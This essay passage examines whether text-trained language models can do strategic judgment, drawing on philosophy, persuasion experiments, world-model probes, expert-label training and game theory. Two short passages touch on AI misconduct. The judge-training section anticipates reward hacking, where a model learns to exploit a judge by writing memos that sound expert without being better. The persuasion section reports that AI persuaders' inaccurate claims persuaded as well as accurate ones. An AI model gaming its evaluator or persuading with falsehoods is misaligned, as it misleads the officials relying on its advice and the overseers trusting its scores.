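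Dreyfus was better at explaining why rule-based systems lacked common sense than at predicting how well they could play chess. Collins (2024) reports in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that Dreyfus predicted no computer would ever beat a grandmaster, because grandmasters take in the board as a whole while programs could only search through possible moves. Dreyfus may have been right about how grandmasters play, but programs were able to beat them by searching a little further ahead.

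Today's models also differ from the systems Dreyfus first criticised, because they learn from examples rather than follow rules written by programmers. In 1992 he accepted that his objection to rules does not apply to neural networks, but he still doubted that they would generalise as people do without humanlike bodies and needs. That question remains unresolved.

Bodily experience plainly matters for driving. It also bears on strategy, since a commander has to know what three nights without sleep do to a company of infantry, but it is less clear whether each strategist needs the experience firsthand or can learn enough about it from other people. Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, grants that a community's language depends on its members' bodies, so creatures that never tired would hardly have a vocabulary for exhaustion. But he argues that an individual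 in the community can learn the language without having that kind of body.

Such a person gains what Collins, a sociologist, calls interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently about a practice one cannot perform, learned by talking with people who can. He acquired it himself over decades among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. Back of Mind's *faking versus making* describes how researchers tested him. Physicists wrote questions, Collins and a physicist answered them by email without looking anything up, and a jury of other physicists tried to tell who was who. Hardly any of the jurors correctly identified Collins.

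This supports the case for text-trained models, since an adviser's job is mostly talk and a minister does not need one who can fly the bomber. But the jury was judging whether Collins sounded like a physicist, and a minister needs advice that is right. Cardiff Met's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* quotes a similar warning from his colleagues about the risks when people mistake AI's fluent language for expertise. Collins also learned through years of conversation with people who could correct him, which is very different from reading.

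Language models have begun to do physical work. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had them control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models left a total of only five dishes in the rack, and none left any laundry in the washing machine.

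The models kept only the notes and code they had written during practice, so whatever they carried over from using that body was in writing. This is a problem for the view that bodily skill can never be put into words. However, the scores do not show how much the practice helped, and the notes were evidently not enough for the models to do laundry.

Results with real robots are weaker but improving fast. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports a 41.2% success rate for GPT-6.2 Astra on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which AI models had failed to do in 143 previous trials. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second among robot-control systems, ahead of any purpose-built design, but finds that most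 real-robot tasks remain unsolved. The method of control matters a great deal. Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they drove the joints themselves, and did better when they supervised a controller that developers had trained in advance.

These results do not test strategy, because a dishwasher does not adapt to the robot as an opponent would. The models also used camera images, so their success does not show that text alone can teach movement. The results do weaken the embodiment claim for physical skills, where it seemed strongest. If a system can tie a knot without having grown up in a human body, a sceptic needs a specific reason to think that assessing a blockade requires that experience.

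### Local knowledge and living with the results

The third claim draws on arguments about knowledge that only people on the spot have. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic version in 1945. One of his examples is a shipper who makes his living by knowing which cargo steamers would otherwise sail empty or half-full. Millions of people hold bits of knowledge like this, which go out of date quickly and never enter the statistics. Hayek reasoned that a central planner cannot collect this knowledge in time, so the people who have it should make the decisions. Prices would tell them what they need to know about everyone else.

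Hayek's argument applies easily to war, since a platoon commander knows which bridge is down before headquarters does. But it concerns who has the information and when, and the commander can send that information in a message. The argument also counts equally against a minister in the capital and a model if both depend on the same reports from the front, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

The political scientist James Scott comes closer to what the sceptic needs. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he attacked the belief that the bureaucratic planner with a map knows best, as the review *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* describes it. He contrasted the planner's knowledge with *metis*, a Greek word for what a definition quoted by the Schumacher Center for a New Economics describes as the practical skill and acquired intelligence people use to cope with changing natural and human surroundings.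 For example, a harbour pilot knows the tides and sandbanks of one port, whereas a navigator's general knowledge works in any sea. In a passage reproduced in Angry Bear's *Book Review and Analysis* (2025), Scott says that metis is most valuable where conditions change, some facts are unknown and the particulars matter. He counted war and diplomacy among the activities that rely heavily on metis, because a general faces an opponent trying to outwit him.

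On Scott's view, strategy requires fitting rules of thumb to particular cases, and people learn to do this only by practising on similar cases, so books are not enough. The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is also a problem for sceptics of text-trained AI, because human strategists facing a novel crisis have not practised on similar cases either.

Neither Hayek nor Scott shows that learners have to suffer for their mistakes. Superforecasters predict well about conflicts they have no part in, so scores can apparently replace much of the role of personal loss in learning to predict. Lived consequences may matter more for values. In October 1962, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he had taken part in two wars and knew that war ends only after it has rolled through cities and villages. A leader who has seen this may count war as a heavier loss than one who has read about it, and that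 difference can decide whether the leader sends an ultimatum or waits. This is a reason to prefer such a leader to a model, but also to any politician who knows war only from books. Experience of war does not reliably make leaders more reluctant to fight, since Hitler had served in the trenches.

### Practised persuaders against AI

Persuasion is a fairer test of what practice adds, because persuaders can often see quickly how they are doing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people across 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their support for a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader, usually for about a quarter of an hour, and rated the policy again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. The researchers measured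 each effect against a chat about a neutral topic.

Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more. The debaters had chosen the issues and averaged eight hours of paid preparation. Professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations moved opinion by 6.9 points, and AI moved it 5.9 points more. In a fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

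Most of the advantage seems to have come from volume. AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it tied with debaters who had returned for eight hours of coaching. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. The experiments therefore provide no evidence that AI had finer tact than the champions. But even the tie is evidence against the view that learning to persuade takes a lifetime among people. *This House Debates AI* reports that an older and weaker model, Llama 3.1, had already won 51.2% of 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters.

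The canvassers may have been at a disadvantage because they had to persuade by text, without their voices or faces. A larger problem is that all these conversations differed from diplomacy. The participants were strangers with at most a pound at stake, and none of them was trying to get anything out of the persuader. Foreign ministers have their own aims, staff who check every claim, and memories of past broken promises. Hackenburg and colleagues say that experienced negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

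### Trust, stakes and membership of a group

Collins's objection to language models concerns groups more than bodies. In his 2024 paper, he speculates that children learn what truth is in a small family whose members consistently call things by the same names. Research scientists also work in small groups, often face to face, and have to trust one another's reports. A language model starts instead with the internet, where opposing opinions appear together, and people correct it afterwards. Collins adds that a baby born able to read and given only the internet would not form a stable picture of the world either, so his objection does not depend on consciousness. He was writing about an early ChatGPT, which had credited him with books he never wrote. He allows that later systems able to understand speech and recognise objects might acquire something like an upbringing.

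Collins and Thorne apply this to deciding what to take seriously. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a professionally written paper in which a physics professor attacked their standard method. They recognised it as fringe work and ignored it. Some had never heard of the author or the journal, and others noticed that the journal's contributors mostly cited each other. Collins and Thorne say that physicists learn to make such judgments largely by talking in closed groups, which language models cannot join. An intelligence chief makes a similar judgment when she decides which of a hundred reports should reach the president. But the physicists could give most of their reasons, and an agent with a search tool could check several of them. Collins and Thorne report no test of whether a model would have rejected the paper.

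Collins and Thorne tested something related with a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a car is in one of three boxes and goats are in the other two. A contestant picks box A, the host opens box C to show a goat, and the contestant may switch to B. Switching wins the car two times out of three. Collins and Thorne set the game after the apocalypse, when a goat might be worth more than a car and the contestant should keep box A. In April 2025, all 20 language models they asked recommended switching. None considered that the prizes might have changed in value, though all ten people whose answers the researchers counted did.

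Giving the standard answer without noticing that the stakes have changed would be a serious fault in a crisis adviser. The comparison is less clear-cut than it looks, because Collins and Thorne discarded four other human replies, two for giving no explanation and two for disputing the original solution. The models are also well over a year out of date. Collins and Thorne expected newer models to solve the puzzle once people had discussed it online, and said this would not show that the models had become smarter. Their explanation is hard to refute unless somebody keeps inventing puzzles and testing models on them before publishing the puzzles.

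Giving models more to learn from could fix part of the problem. *More problems of large language models in comparison with human knowledge* (2026), by Collins, Thorne and two colleagues, traces 13 kinds of failure mainly to the sources of the models' information. Collins and Thorne can imagine placing a model among the physicists to learn from their conversation, but they think it would still lack the general apprenticeship in physics that comes first.

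The strongest remaining version of the sceptical claim is about what people will tell each other. An ambassador may admit to an old colleague that her government is divided, because she has known him for twenty years and he would lose his career if he repeated it. A president's promise is credible partly because breaking it will hurt him. A model has no career to lose and no old colleagues, so people may withhold things from it or take its offers less seriously. Tests in which everyone reads the same page or chats with a stranger cannot detect this effect.

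It is a better argument for keeping people in the room than for ignoring the model, since the colleague could pass on what he heard if he can do so without betraying the ambassador's trust. Membership can also distort judgment. In 1961 the historian Arthur Schlesinger, then working in Kennedy's White House, thought the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba was a mistake. He put his objections to the president in writing, but his place in the group, which had given him access to the plan, also made it harder for him to speak against it. He said little in the decisive meetings and later reproached himself for his silence.

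## What text carries and what other training adds

Historians know about Schlesinger's silence because he wrote about it afterwards. A language model trained on his memoirs can learn that an adviser may keep quiet about a plan he opposes. Some of the knowledge behind strategic judgment never gets into text, but some does, sometimes without the writer intending it, so the premise that text does not carry this knowledge is too broad.

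### Why predicting words can require a guess about people

Suppose a woman in a transcript is selling her company and has just received a low offer. A model in pre-training must assign probabilities to her reply. Say half of such sellers have a second buyer waiting and reject low offers 90% of the time, while the other half have no other buyer and reject them 20% of the time. A model that cannot distinguish the two groups does best by assigning rejection a probability of 0.55, which gives an average error of 0.69 on the logarithmic measure used in pre-training. A model that infers from her earlier remarks whether she has another buyer can lower the error to 0.41. Training strengthens whatever lowers the error, so it favours a network that picks up signs of her position, even if no sentence in the transcript states it.

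Training a network to predict text doesn't reward it for representing causes that don't affect the text. It also rewards a shortcut as much as an understanding of the seller's position if both predict equally well. For example, if desperate sellers in the training data write shorter sentences, the model can identify them by counting words, but this will fail when a desperate seller writes long sentences.

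### The octopus on the cable

The best-known argument that this kind of prediction cannot add up to understanding is a thought experiment in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by underwater telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

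The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to messages that looked similar. A may well be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, when a bear attacks A and she begs for advice on making a weapon with only some sticks, the octopus cannot help her.

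Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intention that a speaker can use it to communicate. Understanding means getting from *e* to *i*. The octopus in their thought experiment has seen many expressions but no intentions, so in their view it can't learn how the two are connected. The definition suits strategy fairly well, because a foreign minister reading a note from a rival government has to work out from its words what the rival wants, and the rival may be trying to stop her.

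According to the essay *To Dissect an Octopus*, the dispute began with a blog post and a long argument on Twitter in 2018. Critics have since made several replies, including that the octopus has read too little. When Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give ordinary safety advice, because people have written a great deal about bears. This defeats the example more than the argument, since Bender and Koller had in mind an emergency that the training text didn't cover.

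Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill raised a deeper objection in 2022, arguing that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which text can show. Their argument is most plausible for words like "deterrence" or "armistice", because nobody learns them by having someone point to an example.

A third reply, which matters more for strategy, is that people often write about their own and other people's intentions. The written record contains the ultimatum, the private diary of the man who drafted it and the historian's account of what he hoped to achieve. Bender and Koller could answer that a diary is only more form, and that a learner with nothing but Chinese dictionaries would never find out what the Chinese words refer to. They may be right about reference, but a model can still learn that governments which send a certain kind of note usually back down. A minister could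 use that prediction whether or not the model meets a philosopher's definition of understanding. Their claim also covers only systems trained purely to predict strings of text, and the leading models are no longer trained only that way.

### Board positions and street maps

Researchers can partly check whether a network has learned about the process that produced its data or only a set of shortcuts. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "E3, D3", without giving it the rules or any description of the board. They then trained simple programs called probes to predict, from the network's internal activity, whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white. The best probes got fewer than 2% of the squares wrong. When the researchers altered the internal activity so that one disc changed colour, the model's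 predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was evidently using something like a picture of the board.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less encouraging result in 2024 with taxi journeys. Their models learned from turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan and almost always proposed a legal next turn. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' answers contained streets that do not exist, some passing over others. The flaw hardly mattered on ordinary journeys, but when the researchers forced an unexpected turn about 1% of the time, one model's success in reaching its destination fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds. A model trained on random wanderings coped much better than one trained on efficient routes, probably because its training data showed what happens after a bad turn.

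In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and three colleagues trained a model on the orbits of simulated planets, and it predicted the planets' positions accurately. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets. Its answers implied a law that differed from Newton's and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

All these networks were tiny and learned from one kind of data, so the results do not carry over directly to a model trained on millions of books, including books on Newton. They do show that accurate prediction in normal conditions is weak evidence of a sound internal map, and that the way to test the map is to force a detour, as opponents do in a crisis. The contrast between efficient routes and random wandering is also a little worrying, because the written record of statecraft contains many moves that somebody thought sensible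 and far fewer that nobody dared to make.

### What the written record of strategy leaves out

The end of the Cuban missile crisis shows how much can be missing from the written record. On 27 October 1962 Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey within a few months if Moscow kept the promise secret. Khrushchev then described the arrangement in a letter, which Robert Kennedy handed back because he did not want the deal on paper. His posthumous memoir, *Thirteen Days* (1969), does not state the deal plainly. Theodore Sorensen, who edited the book, admitted twenty years later that he had removed the explicit account.

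In most accounts published before the late 1980s, Khrushchev withdrew because Kennedy stood firm. A model trained on the books of 1985 would have learned a lesson about the value of resolve from a case that also involved a trade, as did a generation of officers and officials who read the same books. A model trained today can also draw on the corrected account, but it has no such correction for recent crises, whose participants are still writing their memoirs.

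Other decisions leave no written record. A prime minister who considers an ultimatum over dinner and drops the idea may never mention it again, and a historian will see only that no ultimatum was sent. Much of good judgment goes unrecorded in this way, because people who avoid a bad war rarely write down how they did it.

Failures are also under-reported, which can badly mislead readers. Suppose 100 companies try to drive out a rival by selling below cost, and 10 succeed. If business writers describe 8 of the successes but only 9 of the 90 failures, the tactic succeeds in 8 of the 17 published accounts. It will appear to work 47% of the time, when it really works 10% of the time. Neither reading more accounts of the same kind nor using a larger model will correct this error.

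People who have worked in government or business know some of what the written record omits, because they were there. This gives them an advantage over a text-trained model, but a limited one. An ambassador has inside knowledge of a few dozen negotiations and has only read about the rest. She can also share much of what she knows with an adviser.

### The pull of the common view

Even a complete record would contain more conventional opinion than insight. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that a language model must therefore side with the consensus. They imagine a model in 1633 trained on everything published up to that year. Aristotle, Ptolemy and the popular textbooks all taught that the sun goes round the earth, and Copernicus was a rare dissenter. The model would call Galileo deluded, and would be more likely to endorse the astrology of Tycho Brahe, an eminent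 astronomer whose writings on the subject were popular.

Felin and Holweg use the history of flight to show how people get beyond the consensus. Before 1903, the evidence seemed to rule out powered flight. The scientist Joseph LeConte had pointed out that the heaviest birds cannot fly, Lord Kelvin had declared powered flight impossible, and the pioneer Otto Lilienthal had died trying to fly. Nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded, Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of a crowd. Wilbur Wright described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible." He and Orville broke the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and ran experiments on each. Felin and Holweg argue that the belief came first and led the brothers to the evidence. The two researchers think a system that only fits past data cannot find new evidence in this way.

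*Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) argues that rare ideas get almost no chance of appearing in a model's output, because a network assigns higher probabilities to wording that was frequent in its training data, and the software that picks each word usually discards the least likely candidates. His best evidence comes from experiments that R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues published in 2023. Models could decode a message in which every letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet, a common trick on the internet, but failed when the shift was 2 or 8 places, which is no harder. They also recalled the birthdays of very famous people 99% of the time and those of obscure people about 23% of the time. McBride ranks summarising documents and applying a standard framework among the easiest business tasks for a model. He ranks inventing a new strategy, deciding under deep uncertainty and planning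 over many years among the hardest, because the most valuable strategies tend to be ones that most people think are wrong.

The bias described in both arguments is real, and an official who asks a chatbot a bland question should expect a conventional answer. But Felin and Holweg admit that they picked a case in which the rebels were right, and that it is hard to tell in advance which strange beliefs will prove correct. For each success like the Wrights', there were many inventors whom Kelvin was right to doubt. A minister with no wind tunnel who followed expert opinion in 1903 would have made the same mistake as the model, but in most years following it would have been wise.

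The mechanism is also weaker than McBride suggests, because a series of likely steps can produce an unlikely whole. If a plan has a hundred steps, and each has a probability of 0.9 given the steps before it, the whole plan has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. A model can therefore pick a likely word at every point and still write something that nobody has written before, though it may not be good.

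In an early experiment, described in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) compared a model with start-up founders, who are supposed to stand out for their originality. They took ten business plans submitted to a European accelerator, five accepted and five rejected. They gave GPT-3.5, already an old model, each founder's description of the problem and had it write the rest of the plan. They corrected the founders' spelling and grammar, and then 250 people with investing experience rated one version of each plan without knowing who had written it. The model's plans scored slightly higher on average, by 0.14 standard deviations. That advantage came entirely from the comparison with rejected founders, and the model roughly tied with the accepted ones. In a second study, they had a model score 138 plans from a start-up competition, and its scores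 correlated at 0.52 with those of the investors on the judging panel.

The experiment shows that a model could write and assess plans much as competent people in the field do. It is weaker evidence against the claim about novelty. Raters may prefer plans that resemble ones they have seen succeed, in which case a model that only repeated conventional wisdom would score well. Nobody ran the companies to see which plans made money. The later Kickstarter study is better evidence because it compared forecasts with the sums that projects raised, though it tested picking winners, not inventing strategies.

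### Models that stop at 1913 or 1930

Researchers have begun to build something close to Felin and Holweg's imaginary model. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including newspapers, patents and legal cases. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, whose training text stops a generation earlier. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces Polish models limited to text from before 1918, lists several others. The Ranke-4B models have cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946. ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, so that economists can test a model's forecasts on events that happened after its training text was written.

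Levine and colleagues measured how much probability their model gave to the wording of short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. The probability fell for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. They also gave the model a few example programs in Python, a language invented some sixty years after its training text ends, and had it write new ones. Given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That change is small, and all the model's correct programs were either one line long or slight changes to the examples, but no text from 1930 contains the decoder.

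These models are too weak to settle the argument about novelty. A poor answer from one of them might reflect its size or badly scanned books, and a good one might reflect later material that leaked into its training data. The 1930 model, for example, learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany because the filter meant to exclude such material let some through. The TypewriterLM paper checks for leaks by asking about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, but it uses a modern model to choose the events and mark the answers, which favours events that the modern model learned about.

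A stronger model of this kind would allow a much better test of strategy than any puzzle about Galileo. Researchers could give it the diplomatic telegrams of July 1914, one day at a time, and compare its advice with what ministers decided. They would have to be very sure that its training data contained no history of the war.

### What the new mathematics shows

Models can produce new ideas in mathematics despite a bias towards frequent wording. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about which problems computers cannot solve even approximately in a reasonable time. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. This contradicts McBride's March 2026 article, which attributed models' best mathematical results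 mostly to recombining familiar patterns and said the way models are built puts scientific breakthroughs out of reach.

Sceptics about strategy can accept all this and still object that a mathematician can check answers in a way a minister can't. A proof is either right or wrong, a program can often check it, and a correct proof stays correct. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that the company's model had worked on about 4,000 problems and solved or made progress on 372, roughly one in eleven. That is an excellent result for mathematics, because checking weeds out the failures and they waste only computing time. But a minister who receives eleven bold plans, one of them brilliant, is no better off unless she can tell which one it is.

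Felin and Holweg's best point still holds: it is hard to tell a belief that is ahead of its time from one that is merely wrong. Mathematicians have proof checkers and the Wrights had gliders, but a government planning a blockade has no equivalent test. A rival who sees the blockade coming can also send its ships early, whereas a conjecture doesn't change when mathematicians try to prove it. And somebody had already stated the conjecture, while a strategist often has to decide what the problem is.

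*Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, predicts that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure rather than where the reasoning is deepest. It distinguishes four levels of strategic reasoning: forecasting what happens if a trend continues, estimating the effect of a familiar action, judging an action that is new to the firm by analogy with others, and building a new account of how a desired future could come about. A company can check its sales forecast every month, but it may wait ten years to learn whether a new business model was a good idea, and even then it will not know how the alternatives would have turned out. The new proofs are good evidence that models can invent, which the fourth level requires, but much weaker evidence that they can judge their inventions when no checker exists.

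### Learning from results

The AI systems behind the proofs learned from more than predicting text, which weakens the premise that a text-trained model has no other source of knowledge. Reinforcement learning can overturn what the text made likely. For example, a model that has read thousands of negotiations might open with a threat 99% of the time and with a question 1% of the time. Suppose that in its practice environment, threats win a deal 20% of the time and questions 80%. If a deal scores 1 and no deal scores 0, the average score is about 0.21. A common training method makes a move more likely if it scored above that average and less likely if it scored below, in proportion to the difference. Questions usually score above the average and threats usually score below it, so the model asks a question slightly more often after each round of practice, until it opens with a question most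 of the time.

Where a score is available, this answers McBride's worry about frequency, provided the model tries the better move at least occasionally. If training on text has made that move a one-in-a-billion choice, practice may never produce it.

In self-play, a model plays against a copy of itself. When one side finds a trick, training strengthens whatever defeats it, so the opponent gets harder to beat as the player improves. Self-play needs no human examples, and DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go from the rules alone. But self-play does need rules and a definite end at which a program can determine the winner. Two copies of a model can play out a trade war thousands of times, but only in a simulation where somebody has decided how voters and markets will react.

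In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but cannot take it beyond what people already know. They point out that a system trained to reason like people of a thousand years ago might have explained the physical world in religious terms, and one trained on the thought of three hundred years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To go further, they argue, a system has to act in the world and learn from the results. They want agents that learn over months or years from a continuous stream of actions and results, with goals tied to measurements such as a user's heart rate, a student's exam marks or the level of carbon dioxide in the air.

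Silver and Sutton agree with Felin and Holweg about the limits of text but reject their conclusion about machines. If they are right, "it has only read about it" describes a stage of training that models can move past. Their method depends on measurable feedback, however. A heart monitor gives a reading every second and an exam mark arrives within weeks, but no instrument measures whether an alliance is getting weaker.

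### Judgment passed on by example

Where nobody can score the result, developers can still use experts' verdicts. This can pass on tacit knowledge, because experts can usually make a judgment even when they cannot explain it. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (2026) describes a trial at the hedge fund, whose investment analysts receive far more articles, reports and emails than they can read. The researchers wanted a model to pick out what deserved attention. The analysts found these choices easy but struggled to explain them. One news article, for example, touched on both American designs on Greenland and tariffs on China. An investor could see at once that markets would react to the tariffs and probably ignore Greenland.

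Given a plain description of each of six tasks, leading models agreed with the firm's investors only about half the time. Fuller instructions written by experts raised agreement to the mid-70s, with the best leading model reaching 78.2%. The researchers then trained an openly available model, Qwen3-235B, by reinforcement learning on labelled examples, and it reached 84.7%. They had first bought labels from non-experts, but many were wrong. So they trained a model on these cheap labels and sent the firm's own experts only the cases where its answers still differed from the labels.

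The labels taught the model something that neither public text nor the experts' written instructions had supplied. But at least for sorting documents, the experts could put much of their judgment into words when pressed, and the part they couldn't was fairly small. Their written instructions account for a gain of around 25 points, and training on labels added about 6 or 7 more over the best competitor.

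Bridgewater has an interest in the result because it sells investment management on the strength of its special judgment. Thinking Machines Lab, which supplied the training software, also published the study. The leading models the study tested are well behind those of late 2026. More importantly, the score measures agreement with Bridgewater's investors, not whether the articles they chose led to profitable trades. Training of this kind copies an expert's mistakes as well as her insight, and an expert can be confident and consistent but wrong, like the typhoid doctor who infected his own patients.

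*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tried the same approach on arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety strategy, where no answer sheet exists. The researchers trained a fairly small model, Qwen 3.6-27B, to predict experts' ratings of critiques of such arguments. Training on a few hundred examples closed about half the gap between it and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. On one test set, the untrained model gave very high marks to 29% of the worthless critiques written by AI, while the trained model gave such marks to none. The gain persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model had not just memorised phrases.

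Developers could use such a judge to score another model's strategic advice and train that model on the scores. The researchers expect this to cause problems, because a model trained to get high scores from a judge tends to exploit the judge's weaknesses. For example, the model might learn to write memos that sound like the ones experts admire without giving better advice.

### Too few crises to learn from

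Judgment about war and peace is hard to learn from results because there are so few of them. If one way of handling a nuclear crisis led to war 10% of the time and another 20%, a researcher would need to see about 200 crises handled each way to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The world has had perhaps a couple of dozen nuclear crises, depending on what counts, and more computing power cannot extract information that those cases don't contain.

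The results that do exist arrive late and are hard to interpret. Csaszar and colleagues list "delayed and noisy feedback" among the difficulties of business strategy, and the problem is worse in diplomacy. A security guarantee given this year may prevent a war in fifteen years, or cause one, and by then many other decisions will have affected the outcome. In the practice negotiation, the model could try both openings against the same opponent and compare the results. Real diplomatic decisions can't be repeated this way, so nobody can test whether Khrushchev would still have withdrawn in October 1962 if the missiles had stayed in Turkey.

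Developers can build simulations and rerun them as often as they like. But a simulated Khrushchev will behave as his designers expect, or as a language model predicts from texts about him, so the simulation will reproduce the gaps in the written record. A model that has practised against him a million times will be very good at beating the simulated Khrushchev, but the same strategies might not have worked against the real one.

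A text-trained model can learn from more than text, but for the decisions that matter most, it can learn almost only from text. People are in a similar position, since presidents got most of what they know about nuclear crises from briefings and books. A person may also have learned from smaller conflicts, such as strikes, elections and trade talks, where results come more often. Developers can train a model on these too, and give it far more practice than a person could get. But skill at settling a strike may not help either a politician or a model with an ultimatum.

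## Opponents who adapt

A union that lost its last strike will plan the next one differently, so an employer who repeats its winning tactics may find the union ready for them. The last premise of the sceptical argument is that text-trained models fail in contests like this because they have fixed habits that a rival can find and exploit. Game theory has a measure of how much a player can lose because of such habits.

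### Playing safe and exploiting weakness

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given way of playing. At an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither can gain by changing alone. A strategy's exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent can gain against it, compared with what she would get at equilibrium. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, define it in a form equivalent to

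ε(σ) = v(BR(σ), σ) − v*

Here σ is the strategy, BR(σ) is the opponent's best response to it, v is the opponent's average winnings, and v* is what she would win at equilibrium.

In a game of rock-paper-scissors, a win scores one point and a loss scores minus one. Ann plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Ben notices and always plays paper. He wins when she plays rock, which is half the rounds, and loses when she plays scissors, which is a quarter, so he gains 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round. Always playing rock would break even and always playing scissors would lose 0.25 a round, so paper is his best choice. The equilibrium value of the game is 0, so Ann's exploitability is 0.25.

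Ben is now far easier to beat than Ann was. If she notices and switches to scissors, he loses a point every round. He could avoid this by choosing each option at random a third of the time, which nobody can beat on average, even if they know his strategy. But then he would gain nothing from Ann's preference for rock. If he tosses a coin each round to decide between paper and the even mix, he gains 0.125 and his exploitability is 0.5. Choosing paper more often would increase both.

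Caen and his co-authors measured this trade-off in a small version of poker with a six-card deck. They trained a neural network, though not a language model, to move away from equilibrium play as an opponent's habits became clear. Against twelve flawed opponents, it won an average of 0.106 big blinds a hand more than equilibrium play did (the big blind is a compulsory bet that serves as poker's unit of account). About two thirds of that gain came from a single opponent that raised wildly. Against one that called slightly too often, the network did 0.171 big blinds a hand worse than equilibrium play. To check the network's safety, the researchers had it play an equilibrium opponent. It lost only 0.050 big blinds a hand, but such an opponent doesn't try to exploit weaknesses.

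### Where equilibrium gives less guidance

Equilibrium play protects Ben because the game has two players with opposed interests. In such games every equilibrium is worth the same, and a player who follows an equilibrium strategy is safe whatever the other does. Neither is true when the players' interests are not completely opposed. If two cars meet on a narrow road, both drivers keeping left is an equilibrium and so is both keeping right, but a driver who keeps left risks a collision if the other keeps right. A standoff between two governments can have one equilibrium in which the first backs down and another in which the second does, and the theory does not determine which will occur. With three or more players, two can also combine against a third who is playing sensibly.

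The calculation also requires a full list of the possible moves and how much each player values each outcome. American officials in October 1962 did not know about the tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba, so even a perfect calculation would have relied on an incomplete list of moves.

Negotiation may have no strategy that is best against everybody. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this for two simple bargaining games in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*. If one seller gives way only to flattery and another only to threats, a buyer who doesn't yet know which one she faces cannot do as well as possible against both. The researchers also gave a language model seven sets of instructions, such as to be cunning, desperate or fair, and none worked best against all the others. A good negotiator therefore has to learn about the person across the table.

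### The attacks on superhuman Go programs

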